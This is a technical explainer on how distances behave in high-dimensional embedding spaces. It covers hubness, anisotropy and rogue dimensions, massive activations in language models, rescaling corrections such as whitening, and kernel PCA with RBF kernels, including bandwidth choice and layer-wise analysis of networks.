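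Width can't explain why the estimates change between layers, because all three language models have 4,096 numbers in every layer. (A wider model might still have less contrast overall, but this comparison doesn't test that.) The average cosine similarity between passages hardly changed with depth either, staying around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia. Vector lengths did grow, much as the neighbour distances did, but uniform growth alone wouldn't change the estimates, because multiplying every vector by the same number leaves T₂/T₁ unchanged.

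The closest match was an entropy measure of how evenly the variance spreads over the principal directions. Like the estimates, it rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and Schulte and Rügamer saw a similar link in image networks. This is only a correlation, but the link is plausible because data spread evenly over many directions behave more like data with independent coordinates.

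### Hubs

Contrast compares the nearest neighbour with the average point, regardless of which points end up as neighbours. To study which points do, Radovanović and colleagues used the *k-occurrence* of a point x, written Nₖ(x), which is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so Nₖ averages k over the dataset. In low dimensions most points have a value fairly close to k, but in high dimensions a few points, the hubs, have very large values, and many "antihubs" have a value of zero. A common summary is the skewness of Nₖ, the average of ((Nₖ − mean)/standard deviation)³, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

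The Gaussian shell from the previous section shows how hubs arise. The squared distance between two of its points is close to the sum of their squared lengths, which is 8,192 for two points of the typical length, 64. A point of length 62 is shorter than all but about one in 400, and its squared distance from a typical point averages 64² + 62² = 7,940. That is 252 less than usual, about twice the random variation from the angle between the vectors. The point's short length reduces its distance to every query, so it appears in many neighbour lists without being similar to anything in particular.

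High dimension alone does not produce hubs. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, so that no point was more central than another, and the hubs disappeared. Like earlier work, they attribute hubness to uneven density, because a point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side.

They then measured hubness in networks that people use to judge generated images and audio. The images came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and collections of faces and bedrooms, and the audio came from a music archive. With k = 5, they compared how often the top 1% of points occurred with the average, and counted the antihubs. Without hubness, the top 1% would occur slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and fewer than 1% of points would be antihubs.

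| Network | Width | Top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

Even in the mildest image case, ImageNet in DINOv2, one picture in ten was never among any other picture's five nearest neighbours. The wider networks generally did worse, but they also differ in training and design, so the table doesn't show that width is the cause.

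### Meaningful hubs and nuisance hubs

Some hubs are legitimately close to many other items. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They gave every model 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections, set k to 10, and counted any item with a k-occurrence of at least 100 as a hub.

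A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary against the current passage. Nielsen and colleagues treated one minus the predicted probability as a distance, so a passage's ten nearest neighbours are the ten most likely next tokens. They proved that this distance does not concentrate unless the predictions approach a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The k-occurrences were still extremely skewed, with a skewness above 40 for every model and collection, and each model had at least one token that was among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 10,000 passages.

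Those hubs were tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often reasonable predictions. In Pythia, their k-occurrences on one text collection had a rank correlation of 0.71 with how often the tokens appeared in that collection, but only 0.25 with how often they appeared in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, against 28% for other tokens. The higher accuracy isn't surprising, because common words are easier to predict, but it shows that these hubs are not just noise, and removing them would make the predictions worse.

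Nielsen and colleagues found very different hubs when they compared passages with passages by Euclidean distance. Skewness ranged from about 3 in OLMo to 43 in Mistral, and the hubs they inspected, which they call *nuisance hubs*, were mostly close to passages with unrelated meanings. In Pythia, skewness on one collection was 1.5 early in training and 12.4 at the end, with a much higher value in between. The width of the layer never changed, so these hubs must come from how training arranged the vectors.

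Comparing the models' vocabulary vectors with one another gave the most extreme result. In Llama, one token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others. The top hubs in most models were junk tokens such as padding markers and long runs of spaces. Yet the distances in Llama, Mistral and OLMo ranged down to zero, so they did not look concentrated. Dividing each vector by its length cut the skewness in OLMo from 48 to 3 but raised it in OPT from 134 to 188. Vector length is evidently a large part of the problem in some models but not in others.

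### Correcting for hubs

Salvy and colleagues reduce hubness by rescaling distances. For each point i, let μᵢ be the average distance to its K nearest neighbours, which is small in crowded regions, and let μ̄ be the average of all the μᵢ. Their starting point is an older method called ICDM, which replaces every distance dᵢⱼ with

dᵢⱼ · μ̄ / √(μᵢμⱼ)

and then repeats the calculation with the new distances. Points in crowded regions move further from everything, and isolated points move closer. After ten rounds, every point's average neighbour distance was within 0.17% of the overall mean in all 16 combinations of network and image collection that they checked.

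On average over the data in the table above, ICDM cut the relative frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 to 1.7 and the share of antihubs from 20% to nearly zero. A single round of ICDM reduced these to 3.1 and 3%. Scaling all vectors to unit length helped much less, reducing them only to 6.0 and 12%, so cosine similarity does not eliminate hubness.

GICDM extends the method to generated images, which must not influence the distances among the real ones. It first corrects the real images, then computes a scaling factor for each generated image from its real neighbours alone. If this factor differs too much from the neighbours' own factors, GICDM rejects the image as lying outside the real data. It checks this at two neighbourhood sizes, because an image in an empty region can pass at one size by coincidence.

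On a benchmark of 30 tests for measures of image quality, the correction raised the number of passes from 18 to 23 for the best measure of realism and from 18 to 22 for the best measure of variety. With DINOv3 features on ImageNet, it also raised the correlation between realism scores and how often people mistook generated images for real ones, from 0.67 to 0.82. Salvy and colleagues caution that the correction works only with measures that tolerate outliers among the real images. It also deliberately evens out density, which would be a mistake wherever density carries meaning, as it does for frequent tokens in a language model.

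### Does search become unstable?

*Hubs* appear in many neighbour lists, and those lists might also change when nothing important has changed. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* tested this on synthetic data, with 500 points from each of seven distributions in up to 10,000 dimensions. As dimension grew, small perturbations changed more of each neighbour list and changed the top result more often. Once the coordinates had equal means and variances, cosine similarities behaved almost identically for all seven distributions above about 100 dimensions.

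The paper attributes the instability to the gap between the best and second-best cosine similarity, which shrinks as 1/√d. However, a random error whose length is a fixed fraction of the query's changes each cosine similarity by an amount that also shrinks as 1/√d, so the shrinking gap doesn't imply that search keeps getting less stable as dimension grows. The synthetic points also lack the clusters that preserved search quality in the experiment by Lakshman and colleagues. The paper tested no trained network, and it acknowledges that the structure of real embeddings could weaken or strengthen the effect.

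The evidence from trained networks points to skewed neighbour lists rather than a general collapse of distance. Contrast is well above what independent coordinates of the same width would give. In the Llama vocabulary, the skew is severe even though distances are widely spread, so anyone who relies on nearest neighbours should count k-occurrences as well as measure contrast.

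## How do large norms and dominant directions distort distances?

Distances between a trained network's feature vectors can have good contrast and still carry little information. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so if a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, they determine which points are close. This can happen in any number of dimensions and does happen in many language models.

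### One large coordinate

Take 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates again, but give the first a standard deviation of 100 and leave the others at 1. For two random points, the squared distance breaks down as follows:

| | Mean contribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 20,000 | 28,284 |
| Other 4,095 together | 8,190 | 181 |

Variances add, so the first coordinate accounts for more than 99.99% of the variance in squared distance. Suppose two classes have centres 4 units apart in one of the small coordinates. This adds 16 to the average squared distance between points from different classes, but the standard deviation of the squared distance is now about 28,000, up from 181.

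Relative contrast doesn't reveal this. With 10,000 data points, it rises from 1.04 to roughly 1.7, close to the lowest value that Chen and colleagues measured for BERT embeddings. Contrast alone can't rule out that a single coordinate explains their result, though the similar values don't show that one does.

A coordinate that is large but constant raises cosine similarity without changing Euclidean distance. If the first coordinate were 1,000 for every input, subtraction would cancel it in the Euclidean distance. But the cosine similarity of two random points would be about 0.996, because both vectors would point almost entirely along that coordinate.

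### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for randomly chosen words in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The average would be about zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, but it was high, and in GPT-2's final layer the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Researchers call this *anisotropy* and often describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

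Timkey and van Schijndel (2021, *All Bark and No Bite*) traced most of the effect to a few coordinates, which they called *rogue dimensions*. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is a sum of terms uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), one per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity. All four models below have 768 coordinates per layer.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three |
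|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A constant offset could produce these shares without affecting which pairs look most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinates and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. With one coordinate removed from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. With three removed from GPT-2's final layer, they explained 23%. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

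These coordinates affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the distances. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. Many of the extreme values occurred at full stops or at the first position in the text, so the distances partly reflected punctuation and position.

### Massive activations

Some extreme values matter a great deal to the model, even though they carry almost no information about the input. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined individual numbers in each token's feature vectors. For a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four were far larger, with the largest around 2,600. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

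Setting these four numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%, so the model needs these numbers to be present but not to vary with the input.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of the first token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. They also proved that one very long vector forces a single direction to dominate. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The direction of the first vector captures all of M, plus whatever part of the other vectors lies along it. The best single direction must capture at least as much, so its share of the total squared length is at least

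M / (M + R).

If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, its direction accounts for 99.9% of the vectors' total squared length, even if the others are all perpendicular to it. Subtracting the mean hardly changes this figure.

Leaving out the first token makes a single direction much less dominant in some models but not in others, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers they studied, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Leaving out the first token reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

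Other recent models show the same concentration. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 language models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two principal components were enough to explain 98% of the variance at some layers. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach 98%, yet its average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.99, as high as in Qwen3-8B. We therefore can't tell from a high average cosine whether a few directions dominate the variance.

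Anisotropy doesn't seem to make the models worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most extreme on these measures and also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers, the usual design for language models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, which summarises a text in a running state, and found that the final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a similarity of 0.453.

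Changing the architecture might prevent massive activations, but the evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues eliminated them by training models with explicit bias terms in the attention mechanism, which controls how tokens draw on one another. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models that had a separate protected channel for stable information, but the massive activations reappeared in that channel.

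### Why cosine similarity helps only partly

Cosine similarity corrects for the length of each vector but not for the scale of each coordinate. In the example with one large coordinate, two points whose first coordinates are 100 and 120 typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Changing 120 to −120 makes it about −0.74, even if the other 4,095 coordinates stay the same.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. On the ten encoders whose variance was spread fairly evenly, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the nine dominated by a few directions, comparing the rank order of each vector's coordinates raised the correlation with reference similarity scores by 0.053 on average over cosine, and L1 distance raised it by 0.028. Cosine was only 0.006 better than Euclidean distance.

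L1 distance is a poor remedy for concentration, but it helps here because it gives less weight to large differences. In the example, the first of the 4,096 coordinates accounts for more than 99.99% of the variation in squared Euclidean distance and about 71% of the variation in L1 distance, so it still dominates L1, though less strongly.

Most of the encoders trained specifically to compare texts were in the well-spread group, so cosine is usually a reasonable choice for them. Cosine is riskier for feature vectors taken directly from a general language model.

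Steck and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even without a dominant direction. Consider a recommender system that predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, the predictions stay the same. But the similarities between items can change completely:

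| Scaling of first coordinate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |

Whether training settles the scale depends on the *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item tables, every such rescaling has the same penalty and the cosine values are arbitrary. In one extreme case, a permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Penalising the two tables separately fixes the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the most meaningful. They did not analyse deep networks, but they expect similar or worse problems there.

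*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that the problem comes from how the models are trained. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, most rescalings would break that requirement. Normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because training has already set an arbitrary scale.

This is a good reply, and Steck and colleagues also suggest training with cosine similarity. However, Bouhsine's proof that no rescaling can satisfy the constraint has a gap. A rescaling can move two items from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps both at length 1 but changes their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, such a rescaling generally doesn't exist, so the argument should usually hold in practice.

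Removing the arbitrariness doesn't guarantee good similarities. Parupudi found that E5-Mistral, although trained with a cosine objective, still had dominant directions and did better with other measures.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the features a network uses most also account for the most variance in its representations. They trained small networks to compute two independent features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were switched on. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, even on new examples.

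*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. If a balanced yes-or-no feature explains a share s of the variance, the average squared distance between inputs that differ on it is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times that between inputs that agree. This ratio is about 3 for the easy feature and only 1.1 for the hard one. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore mostly group inputs by the easy feature, although the network computes both equally well.

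The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because the hard feature can be computed in several ways, which divide its variance among different patterns. When they trained the hard feature first and counted all of those patterns, the gap disappeared. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance.

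The low-variance signals controlled the network's output. Moving a vector along the direction for the hard feature flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing the other answer, and the shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature. But the bias towards easy features is not universal. In one set of image experiments, ResNets represented shape with more variance than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

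Holmström and colleagues found a similar example in large language models. They trained simple classifiers to identify which of ten languages a feature vector came from. At the layers where two components held 98% of the variance, classifiers that used only those components did no better than chance, while classifiers that used the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time.

A reconstruction can therefore explain most of the variance and still have large errors. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct feature vectors from a few learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

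### Four ways to rescale the vectors

Several simple corrections exist, but each can also remove useful information. The four feature vectors used earlier to explain PCA, (7, 6), (3, 2), (6, 3) and (4, 5), illustrate how the corrections differ. The vectors have a variance of 4 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it.

**Centring** subtracts the mean vector, here (5, 4), from every vector. This removes the effect of a constant offset on cosine similarity but leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied a lot. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that penalising high average cosine during training moved the mean of the vectors but did not even out their variance.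 Centring two datasets separately would also erase any difference between their means, which may be the shift we want to detect.

**Standardising** centres the vectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, it was the most successful correction and improved agreement with human judgements in nearly every layer. But it rescales each neuron separately, so it can leave a dominant direction that spans several neurons. In the four-point example, both neurons already have a variance of 2.5, so the diagonal still has four times the variance of the other direction after standardising. Standardising also magnifies neurons that hardly vary, whether they carry a weak signal or only noise.

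**Removing top components** means centring the vectors and subtracting the part of each vector that lies along the leading principal components. Parupudi removed ten components from each encoder. On the nine encoders with dominant directions, cosine's average correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions instead had little effect on the other measures' advantage over cosine. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, which suggests those components held useful information. In the four-point example, removing the diagonal makes (7, 6) and (3, 2) identical, although they were the two points furthest apart.

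**Whitening** rotates the centred vectors onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. The resulting components are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. In the example, (7, 6) is twice as far from the mean as (6, 3) before whitening and equally far from it afterwards. Distance in the whitened space is the Mahalanobis distance, which requires an estimate of the full covariance matrix. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that this becomes resource-intensive in high dimensions.

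Whitening can also make distances concentrate again. In the 4,096-coordinate example at the start of this section, it shrinks the large coordinate to the same scale as the others, and relative contrast falls back to about 1.04. The problem is worse with too few data points. If n points vary in n − 1 independent directions, whitening them with their own covariance makes every pair exactly the same distance apart. For example, any three points in a plane that don't lie on a line become an equilateral triangle. Keeping only the leading components before whitening avoids this but may discard low-variance information, such as the language of a text.

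## How does kernel PCA with a radial basis function kernel work?

Rescaling a set of feature vectors replaces one straight-line distance with another. A kernel can bend the distance instead, and the most common choice is the *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between x and y. The *bandwidth* σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel PCA applies ordinary PCA in this kernel's feature space. It can find clusters and curved patterns that ordinary PCA misses, but it still uses only the Euclidean distances between vectors.

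### Distance in the feature space

If Φ is the map into the feature space, the squared distance between the images of x and y is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y) = 2 − 2k(x, y),

because k(x, x) = 1 for every x. With σ = 1 this gives:

| Euclidean distance | k(x, y) | Squared distance in feature space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1.729 |
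| 3 | 0.011 | 1.978 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.999 |
| 10 | about 10⁻²² | 2.000 |

For nearby points, the new squared distance is approximately the old one divided by σ². Beyond about 3σ it levels off just below 2, so a pair 4 units apart and a pair 10 units apart end up with almost the same new distance.

Distance in the kernel's feature space always rises with Euclidean distance, so every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order, and any hubs remain hubs. A coordinate that dominates Euclidean distance also dominates the kernel.

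An RBF kernel therefore cannot make a single uninformative distance informative. In the earlier example of two classes in 4,096 dimensions, the closer of two points belonged to the query's own class only 53% of the time, and changing σ does not change that figure.

Any gain has to come from combining many pairs. Suppose we average the query's squared distances to 1,000 known members of each class and choose the class with the lower average. The error then falls from 47% to about 7%, because averaging cancels much of the random variation that hides the difference in a single pair. Kernel PCA also combines all the pairs, but without using labels.

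### The algorithm

Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) introduced kernel PCA in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*. The RBF kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so we cannot write down the covariance matrix there. But every direction in which the n mapped points vary is a weighted sum of those points, so kernel PCA only needs to find n weights per component, which it can compute from the Gram matrix.

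1. **Compute the Gram matrix** K, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
2. **Centre it.** From each entry Kᵢⱼ, subtract the mean of row i and the mean of row j, then add the mean of the whole matrix. The result, K̃, is the Gram matrix we would get by subtracting the mean vector from every point in the feature space.
3. **Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues** of K̃. An eigenvector u is a list of n numbers that K̃ merely rescales, so that K̃u = λu, and λ is its eigenvalue. We take each u to have length 1 and sort them from the largest λ to the smallest. The variance along a component is λ/n.
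4. **Scale the weights.** Dividing u by √λ gives weights α₁, …, αₙ for which the component's direction in feature space has length 1.
5. **Project a new point t.** Compute k(t, xᵢ) for every original point and subtract both the mean of these n values and the mean of row i of K. Then add the mean of the whole of K, multiply by αᵢ and sum over i.

For an original point xᵢ, the last step gives √λ·uᵢ. Centring affects the components but not the distances. Alvarez (2026) verifies this entry by entry in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*.

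The RBF kernel depends only on distances, so rotating the feature vectors or reordering the neurons does not change the component scores, but rescaling individual neurons does.

### Three points on a line

Take points at 0, 1 and 10, with σ = 1. The kernel value for 0 and 1 is 0.607, and the values for the other two pairs are effectively zero. After centring, the Gram matrix is:

| | 0 | 1 | 10 |
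|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.397 | 0.004 | −0.401 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.397 | −0.401 |
| 10 | −0.401 | −0.401 | 0.801 |

Its largest eigenvalue is 1.20, with eigenvector (1, 1, −2)/√6. The next is 0.39, with eigenvector (1, −1, 0)/√2. The third is zero, as centring always removes one direction. Multiplying each eigenvector by √λ gives the scores:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
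| 0 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.90 | 0 |

The first component separates the far point from the pair, and the second separates the two points in the pair. Ordinary PCA finds only one component here, because the data have only one coordinate. Kernel PCA can find up to n − 1 components from n points, however few coordinates there are.

A new point at 0.5 scores 0.51 on the first component and 0 on the second, which puts it near the pair and midway between its two points. New points at 5 and 1,000 both score −0.15 on the first component and almost 0 on the second, because they are so far from the original points, relative to σ, that all their kernel values are nearly zero. Similarly, moving the third original point from 10 to 1,000 would leave the table of scores unchanged.

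The same pattern appears with more data. Schölkopf and colleagues applied an RBF kernel to three round clusters in a plane. The first two components separated the clusters, the next three split each cluster in half, and the three after that split each one again, at right angles to the first split.

Kernel PCA can also separate groups that a flat plane can't. In *Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (Wang, 2012), 1,000 points lie near two concentric spheres with radii of 40 and 100. Two points on opposite sides of the inner sphere are 80 apart, but the gap between the spheres is 60, so the distance between two points doesn't reliably show whether they belong to the same group. Ordinary PCA left the groups mixed, but a straight line could separate them after projection onto two components from kernel PCA with an RBF kernel (σ = 27.8).

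This is because a point's similarities to all the other points together identify which sphere it is on, although no single similarity is enough. For points spread evenly over the spheres, the kernel value averages about 0.24 between two inner points, 0.04 between two outer points and 0.01 between an inner and an outer point.

Wang's test on photographs is much weaker evidence. The error rate in telling two people's faces apart fell from 23% with PCA to 12% with kernel PCA, but there were only 26 test images, so kernel PCA got three more photographs right.

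Schölkopf and colleagues ran a larger test with polynomial kernels (powers of the inner product) rather than the RBF kernel. They extracted components from 3,000 handwritten digits of 256 pixels each, trained a linear classifier on those components and tested it on 2,007 other digits. The lowest error was 8.6% with ordinary PCA and 4.0% with kernel PCA. The best kernel result needed 2,048 components, eight times the number of pixels. But even with 32 components each, the best kernel had an error of 8.1%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary PCA.

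The components that kernel PCA finds are hard to interpret. Ordinary PCA finds directions in the original space, so if the data are images, we can view each direction as a picture. A direction in the kernel's feature space may not correspond to any possible input, so we generally have to find an input that approximates it.

### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is too small, all points become equally far apart in feature space. With σ = 0.1 in the three-point example, all three squared distances are 2 and both eigenvalues are 1, so no direction captures more variance than another.

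When the bandwidth σ is very large, all kernel values are nearly 1, and their differences from 1 are proportional to squared Euclidean distance, so kernel PCA approaches ordinary PCA. With σ = 100, the first component holds over 99.9% of the variance and spaces the three points almost exactly as they were on the line. Alvarez proves that the components converge to those of ordinary PCA as σ grows. If σ is measured in units of the median distance, the discrepancy shrinks as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance divided by the median distance.

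The usual compromise is the *median heuristic*, which takes σ from the median distance between pairs of points. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, define it as

σ = √(H/2),

where H is the median squared distance. This gives a typical pair a kernel value of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Some researchers use √H instead, which gives about 0.61.

The rule has no clear origin. Like many papers, *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) cites a 2002 textbook by Schölkopf and Smola for it, but Garreau and colleagues point out that the rule is not in that book.

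The median heuristic can also give a bandwidth that is too large. The distances in the three-point example are 1, 9 and 10, so the median is 9 and σ is about 6.4. The second component, which splits the pair, then holds 1% of the variance, compared with 25% when σ = 1. Real data can have the same problem. With ten classes of equal size, about 90% of pairs come from different classes, so if the classes are well separated, the median reflects the distances between classes and little of the structure within them.

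Garreau and colleagues compared the heuristic with choosing the bandwidth that makes a statistical test as sensitive as possible to the difference between two one-dimensional Gaussians. The two methods gave nearly the same bandwidth when the Gaussians had clearly different means. When the Gaussians differed only in variance, the heuristic's bandwidth was too large, although this did little harm to the test if the difference was small.

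The heuristic has had mixed results in other uses of the kernel. *Density Ratio-based Proxy Causal Learning Without Density Ratios* (2025), on estimating causal effects, found that it was not always best but generally gave robust or comparable results. In a regression experiment in *Adaptive Kernel Ridge Regression with Linear Structure* (2026), a bandwidth based on the median was clearly worse than one chosen by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out data. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) found the heuristic ineffective for models with high-dimensional inputs.

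Cross-validation is the better choice when there is something to predict. Kernel PCA on its own has no labels and no error to minimise, so the median is a reasonable starting point, but several values above and below it are worth trying.

### Measuring how a layer organises a task

Kernel PCA gave researchers an early way to compare the layers of a network. Montavon, Braun and Müller, in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), asked how many kernel components of a layer's feature vectors it takes to solve a task. They kept the d leading components, trained a simple classifier on them and recorded its error, e(d). If the error is low when d is small, the layer has made the task simple, in the sense that inputs with the same label mostly lie close together. They chose the σ with the lowest error separately for each d. (They skipped the centring step, so this is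 not quite the algorithm described above.)

They studied three small networks that recognise handwritten digits: a plain network, a network with the same layers that had first been trained without labels, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained each network on 45,000 images, then used 2,500 new images to compute the components and another 7,500 to measure the error.

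In all three trained networks, the error at a given d fell from layer to layer. The plain network began to separate the digits in its first layers, while the other two did most of this in their last layers. With random weights, each layer of the plain network made the digits harder to recognise, whereas the first layers of the convolutional network made this slightly easier. When the plain network was trained to detect rotated or flipped digits, its layers were even less useful for recognising digits than they were with random weights.

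A longer study, *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011), added small greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles. The error again fell with depth, but this time the plain network reduced it mainly in the last layer, while the other two reduced it over more layers. The 2010 paper had concluded that the best representations come from networks that separate classes only in the last layers, and this result is evidence against that as a general rule.

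The 2011 design also has a weakness, because the researchers analysed the same 10,000 images they had used to train the networks. They trained the networks until they classified 97.5% of these images correctly. Holding out half the images when fitting the final classifier doesn't fix this, because the networks had already learned the labels of both halves. The 2010 results used new images, so they are better evidence that layers simplify a task for inputs the network has not seen.

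Montavon and Müller (2012), in *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines*, averaged the error curve over d to get a single number. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, used a similar summary, the area under the accuracy curve, to compare networks with the visual cortex of macaques. They recorded from 128 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 168 in IT, a later area involved in recognising objects. The images showed objects from seven categories on random backgrounds. The objects' position, size and pose were fixed at the low level of variation and varied more at the medium and high levels.

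| Source of features | Low variation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Simple model of early visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Network of Le et al. (2012) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Network of Krizhevsky et al. (2012) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The last network, now known as AlexNet, nearly matched IT at medium variation and beat it at high variation. Cadieu and colleagues called this a major milestone, since no earlier model they had tested had done it. But they compared 4,096 network features with 168 recording sites, and the animals saw each image for a tenth of a second and had no task to perform. The researchers also expected their electrode placement to make the IT score too low. The table therefore shows that AlexNet's features were about as good as the recorded sample of IT, which may not be as good as IT itself.

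Like ordinary PCA, kernel analysis also relies on variance. A high e(d) at small d means that information about the task is not prominent in the layer, but it may still be present in directions of low variance, as information about a text's language was in the models that Holmström and colleagues studied.

Researchers continued to use the method occasionally. For example, in *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity*, Kulkarni and Karande (2017) trained networks one layer at a time, pushing the kernel value towards 1 for pairs of inputs from the same class and towards 0 for pairs from different classes. They used error curves to check that each layer improved on the last.

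Researchers now usually divide this work among other tools. To find out whether a layer contains particular information, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the layer's features and can detect information in low-variance directions. To compare two layers or networks without reference to a task, they often use centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two centred Gram matrices are. The laboratory behind the 2013 benchmark helped develop Brain-Score, which rates networks' similarity to the brain partly by how well their features predict recorded neural responses.

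## What limits kernel PCA in high dimensions?

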